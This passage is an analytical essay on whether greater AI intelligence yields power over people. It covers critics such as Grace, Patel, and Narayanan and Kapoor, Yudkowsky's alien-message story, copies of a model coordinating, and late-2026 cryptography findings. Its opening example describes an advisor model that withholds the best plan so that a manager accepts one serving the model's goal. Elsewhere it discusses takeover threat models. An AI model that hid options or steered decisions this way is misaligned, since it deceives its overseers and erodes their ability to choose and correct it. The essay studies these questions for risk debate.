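Most conflicts are partial, and in those a clever adviser gains something. In this example, the manager has one plan and the model knows of three others. The invented numbers show how good each plan is for the village and for the model's goal.

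| Plan | Value to the village | Value to the model's goal |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own | 4 | 1 |
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 10 |

The manager would refuse C, which is worse than doing without the model, so a model pursuing its own goal proposes B. The manager accepts because 6 is better than 4, and never hears of A. The model's knowledge gives it real influence over the result, even though the manager could have refused at any time. A second adviser who mentioned plan A would remove most of that influence.

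The right to refuse guarantees the village at least 4, but only if the manager can tell how good each plan is. A manager who mistook C for a good plan would accept it. The persuasion experiments give reason for concern, because people in them could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The formal measures of goal attainment don't yet handle the example well. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate how well a person could attain each goal, they keep the robot's behaviour the same for every goal, because the robot doesn't know which one the person has. In the example, however, the manager's behaviour depends on which goal the manager thinks the model has. A measure of the model's power has to include that reaction, or the two opposed goals will look as attainable as the other eight.

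### The argument from intelligence to power

The argument that superior intelligence would bring superior power runs roughly as follows:

1. A more intelligent agent makes better plans for almost any goal.
2. Better plans give an agent more control over what happens.
3. A narrow channel doesn't stay narrow, because people benefit from a good planner's advice and widen the channel to get more of it.
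4. So an agent much more intelligent than people would end up with more power than people.

The argument needs all of the first three steps, and critics have attacked each one.

### How much better plans can get

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published in 2022, Katja Grace asks how much room there is to improve on human performance. There is none in noughts and crosses. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as useful. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast is worthless, and more intelligence may not extend forecasts by much. In a contest, though, one player can still gain by being better than the other, however good both are.

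Some computer scientists expect AI to surpass people at work that someone can judge soon after it is finished, such as designing a bridge. But running a company or a country depends on events years ahead, where the best possible plan may be only slightly better than a sensible one. They also think a fairer comparison than the usual one is between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm run entirely by AI. Any advantage the all-AI firm had would then have to come from its chief executive.

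Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made this kind of doubt testable in *AI as Normal Technology* by predicting that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a team of experts with simple tools can already get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow.

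The summer 2026 tie between professional forecasters and the best bots fits the prediction so far. But the bots had been well behind little more than a year earlier, and at that rate of improvement they may soon take the lead. If both sides are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the gap should stay close to zero as the models improve. A clear lead for the bots would show that people weren't near that limit. On persuasion, AI has outdone champion debaters, but the experiments mostly measured political opinions and small donations, which are different from acting against one's own interests.

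The inference that greater intelligence produces better plans is sound for many tasks but weak for some. The 2026 results showed that it was possible to far surpass human performance in mathematics. It is much less clear how far AI systems could surpass humans in politics or business, which are the source of most power over other people.

### Stalin, Trevithick and Hawking's cat

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, disputes the inference that better plans lead to more control. He had defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve your goals in many domains. The other person pointed out that this would make the most powerful politicians the most intelligent people. Patel concludes that, by this definition, "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived".

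Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence compares agents that all choose from the same actions. Stalin's power therefore doesn't count against the definition, because he could act through an army and a secret police, which most people cannot do.

The objection still applies to anyone who treats power as proof of intelligence, or expects intelligence to produce power by itself. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel adds that IQ is only modestly related to individuals' income but strongly related to countries' success, because intelligent people benefit those around them. The comparison between countries is weak evidence, since richer countries have better schools and nutrition,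 which raise test scores.

Grace collects similar observations. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but gives them little power over others. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Elephants don't rule gnats, despite being far more intelligent.

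In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* (2016), Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cat psychology for years, but if the cat didn't want to go in, it wouldn't. Cegłowski says the example is fair because an AI without a body would also have to talk to people to get things done. He adds that even Einstein, who could use his hands, would have had to rely on strength rather than intelligence to move the cat, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus in the 1930s.

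These examples are less damaging than they look. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. A cat may win on a given afternoon, but people decide where cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. The emus beat the soldiers, but Australians still decided where to farm. In each case the cleverer side loses a short contest in which it can't use its best means, but wins nearly everything over a longer period. Talking also works much better on people, such as the manager, than on cats, because people can understand an argument or an offer.

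The IQ figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because high positions select for every helpful trait at once. If a person's influence were the sum of ten equally important traits, including intelligence, that varied independently along bell curves, someone with one-in-a-million influence would typically have an IQ of only about 123. With two traits instead of ten, it would be about 150. We should therefore expect leaders to have fairly modest IQs even if intelligence matters just as much as each of the other nine traits.

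Whether an agent's traits add or multiply to produce its influence matters a great deal for AI. If they add, enough intelligence can make up for having no authority, but if they multiply, an agent with no authority has no influence, however intelligent it is. The table of options fits multiplication, because choosing perfectly is no better than choosing at random when only one state is available. Critics of the argument mostly assume that traits multiply. Its defenders reply that a text channel gives an AI some influence as long as somebody reads its output.

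### Culture, tools and the advantage of the human species

People who argue that intelligence brings power often start with the example of humans. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on human decisions. The most obvious difference between the two species is mental.

Grace thinks this explanation gives too much credit to individual minds. A hypothetical Stone Age genius, Alice, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries other people made over thousands of years, and from banks, telephones and other means of coordination. If Grace is right, an AI as intelligent as one person should achieve about as much as Alice, unless it gets access to what society has built.

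Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human ability to tools, including AI, rather than to biology. They think that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for safety, and that intelligence is too poorly defined to stand in for it. Better AI also makes the humans it is compared with more capable, because they can use it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that humans' tools came from their intelligence. That is a fair point about the species, since elephants have had plenty of time to develop similar tools and have not. It explains less about an individual's power, because the intelligence that produced one person's comforts was spread over billions of people, most of whom had very little power themselves.

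A modern language model has read much of what people have written down, so it starts with a large share of the stored knowledge, as Bob does, but like Alice it doesn't automatically get the bank account, the legal rights or the telephone. Whether it gets them depends on what people grant it. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating, which would weaken the objection considerably.

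### Speed and the alien message

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, published *That Alien Message*, a story about a fast civilisation that receives very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice that stars are changing brightness, one star per second. Each change carries one bit. After about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture, and the next picture arrives ten years later.

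In the meantime, nearly all the best minds on Earth work on the first one. By the time the third arrives, they have largely worked out the physics of the world it shows. Much later, they discover that the senders are slow and not very bright. The people eventually gain power over the senders. Measured from the start of the conversation, this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

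The people in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent its builders. The story's strongest point is that a mind can learn a lot even from data that arrives slowly. Each bit can rule out, on average, half the remaining possibilities, so four million bits are enough to single out one possibility among 2^4,000,000. The people make up for receiving few bits by thinking about each one for a long time.

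But data can help answer a question only if they are connected to it, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Film of a falling stone may reveal a lot about gravity but nothing about whether the manager of a waterworks is afraid of losing her job. Present-day models generally don't have this problem because they are trained on a great deal of text about people, but they may have very little information about the particular person reading their output.

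The people are also about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, since they live through half a billion years in three days of the senders' time. Current models write about forty times as fast as a good typist. Even if they think much faster than they write, their speed advantage over humans is far smaller than the people's advantage over the senders.

Thinking faster also speeds up only the part of a job that consists of thinking. If half of a three-year project is thinking and the other half is building and testing, even infinitely fast thought leaves 18 months of work. If thinking is 90% of the project, under four months remain. Speed would therefore make an enormous difference in mathematics and a smaller one in making steel. In the story, the people get past this limit because the unsuspecting senders do things for them. The story is a good argument about how much a fast mind could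 learn, but it assumes the cooperation that critics such as Patel say is hard to get.

### Whether people widen the channel

The last step in the argument is that people will give a useful model more ways to act. A company that profits from a model's advice on spare parts may let the model place small orders, then larger ones. Each time, the model can do more, even though the model itself has not changed.

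There is plenty of evidence that people widen the channels through which AI systems can act. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office got better tools and more branches, even though its first month had gone badly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that people already let AI answer their messages and that the US armed forces use it widely. Competition adds pressure, since a firm that checks every order by hand may lose business to one that doesn't. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many simple environments, most goals give a perfect planner reason to keep its options open. Such a planner would usually prefer a wider channel, though it might not get one.

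Other forces slow the process down. Grace thinks AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people can't be sure what the systems value or how they will behave. If a person with good tools can do the job nearly as well, an employer may prefer the person. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI are outside the system and that better technical design can't remove them. It cites air traffic control as a slow institution that still uses mid-20th-century technology, although everybody can see the drawbacks.

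Delaying the transfer of decisions to AI protects human power less than refusing it. If an organisation handed over 10% of its remaining decisions each year, AI would be making about 65% of them after ten years, though no single year's change would look dramatic. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention this gradual loss as one reason to measure how much power people keep.

However, a wider channel mostly gives a model more power to bring about things that people want. The manager lets the model order parts because its orders have been good for the village. If the model began ordering parts the village didn't need, the manager could stop it, and its relative power would be as small as before. The model would have more relative power if stopping it became too disruptive, perhaps because nobody else remembered how to order parts, or if the manager couldn't tell that the orders were bad. The fact that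 people are connecting AI to more things is therefore weak evidence that AI is gaining power in a conflict. It would be much stronger evidence if people could no longer disconnect it.

### One copy, a thousand copies, a company or a user

In an argument about the power of "the AI", the term may mean one running copy of a model, all the copies together, the company that runs them, or a person who uses one, and the conclusion can be different for each.

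The power of an AI system is easiest to overestimate when only a single copy is running. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, worked on it. One AI slightly more intelligent than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to make such a project drastically shorter.

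A reply published with Patel's essay argues that if thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model shared a goal, people would find it hard to stop them or even to notice what they were doing. Human groups need leaders partly because different people have different skills and aims, whereas one model might combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skills. Grace accepts that total ability matters, and thinks that systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations probably could take over, while systems that add up to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't.

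Identical copies form a group only if they communicate and work towards the same end. One copy may be negotiating for a waterworks while another negotiates for its supplier, each instructed to get the best price for its side. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may add less than a thousand different experts would. Much of this argument depends on how far copies with opposing instructions would favour each other over their users, which researchers can test.

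Companies can do far more than any individual without taking over the world. Grace uses them to test the argument that AI will lead to disaster, because they also pursue goals and seek power, yet people have kept the resulting problems more or less under control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company is made of people, who can refuse orders, resign or tell a journalist. A company staffed by copies of one model would lose much of that protection. Patel expects such automated firms, rather than a single outstanding mind, to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means.

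When a person uses a model, critics and defenders disagree about whether the person or the model deserves credit for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare AI with people who have AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes humans win by definition, since every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. It gives the example of chess, where a person and a computer together could once beat the best computers playing alone, but by around 2013 the person had nothing left to add.

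A person who can't improve on a chess computer's moves can still have power over it. Its owner can switch it off or enter it in a different tournament. Likewise, a king who understands no physics can hire every physicist in the country, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the same point to argue that powerful people do use great intelligence, but it is other people's. Finding out which partner has more power requires looking at what happens when they disagree, because the smarter one may win every argument and still have to follow the other's orders.

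Patel's objection also gives a reason to think that a model could become powerful without being brilliant. If power comes from authority, it is enough for people with authority to follow the model's advice without checking it. A merely competent model that wrote the daily briefings of a hundred governments might have more influence than the greatest mathematician in history, human or artificial.

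### The cryptography findings of late 2026

An unusually clear example of text with large consequences came on 5 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The weaknesses had always been there, but nobody had announced them before.

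The companies had already told the US government, which on 2 December called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027, from several years away. These weaknesses are separate from the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had just published, and they don't affect the new US standards.

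Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Ma (*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026) reports that the companies also restricted access to the research. Johnson (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026) reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent, even though the companies recommend moving faster.

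Defenders of the argument that intelligence leads to power can fairly cite this case. The models had no bodies, money or official position, but their findings were mathematics that could be written down, and within months a government and two of the world's most valuable companies had changed their plans. The case is an exception to Patel's claim that influence depends on trust, because an expert can check a mathematical weakness without trusting whoever found it.

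The critics can point out that people made the decisions. Researchers chose to test the models on cryptography, and the companies chose whom to tell and when. Officials decided what to advise, and thousands of organisations will decide whether to follow that advice. News reports said that the National Security Agency, the US agency responsible for code-breaking, had asked the companies to pause such research. By 8 December the agency was disputing those reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Any such request would have gone to the companies, because they are the ones who can stop the models.

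There is also no sign that the models had aims of their own in the episode. If people had asked them to find weaknesses and they did, their goals matched their users', as with the eight goals that the manager accepted. The findings show that a model's text can have very large effects, but not how a model would fare against people who opposed it, because no such conflict took place.

The findings' importance also came from the world's reliance on cryptography rather than from the models. Banks and governments depend on it, so a flaw in it matters to nearly everyone. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem may have taken just as much intelligence, but no government had to change its plans because of it.

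### What would count as evidence

An experiment on relative power would keep the channel the same and vary the model. Volunteers could manage a simulated waterworks with advice from a model whose assigned goal partly conflicted with theirs. The volunteers would know about the conflict, have a reasonable plan of their own and be free to refuse every proposal. The experimenters would record how often each side got its way, first with a weak model and then with stronger ones.

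If the model's share rose steadily with its ability, even among well-informed volunteers with money at stake, that would be good evidence that intelligence brings relative power through a narrow channel. If the share stayed flat because people refused, the critics would have the better case. If the share rose, but the rise disappeared when the volunteers got a second adviser, that would suggest that the model's advantage came from being the only source of information and that adding an adviser could be a practical remedy.

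Some evidence can come only from outside the laboratory. If firms run entirely by AI consistently outperformed similar firms where people make the long-term decisions with the same AI tools, that would count against the view that strategy leaves little room for improvement. If the two kinds of firm did about equally well for years while the models kept improving, that would support it.

It would also help to know how often organisations take authority back from AI systems, and how much disruption this causes. A hospital or a waterworks could practise working without its model for a day, as many already practise for power cuts. If such trials went smoothly, people would have good reason to think they could still take back the power they had delegated. If staff found each year that they could do less without the model, the model's channel of action would have widened in the most important way,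 regardless of what the model was like or whether it had goals.
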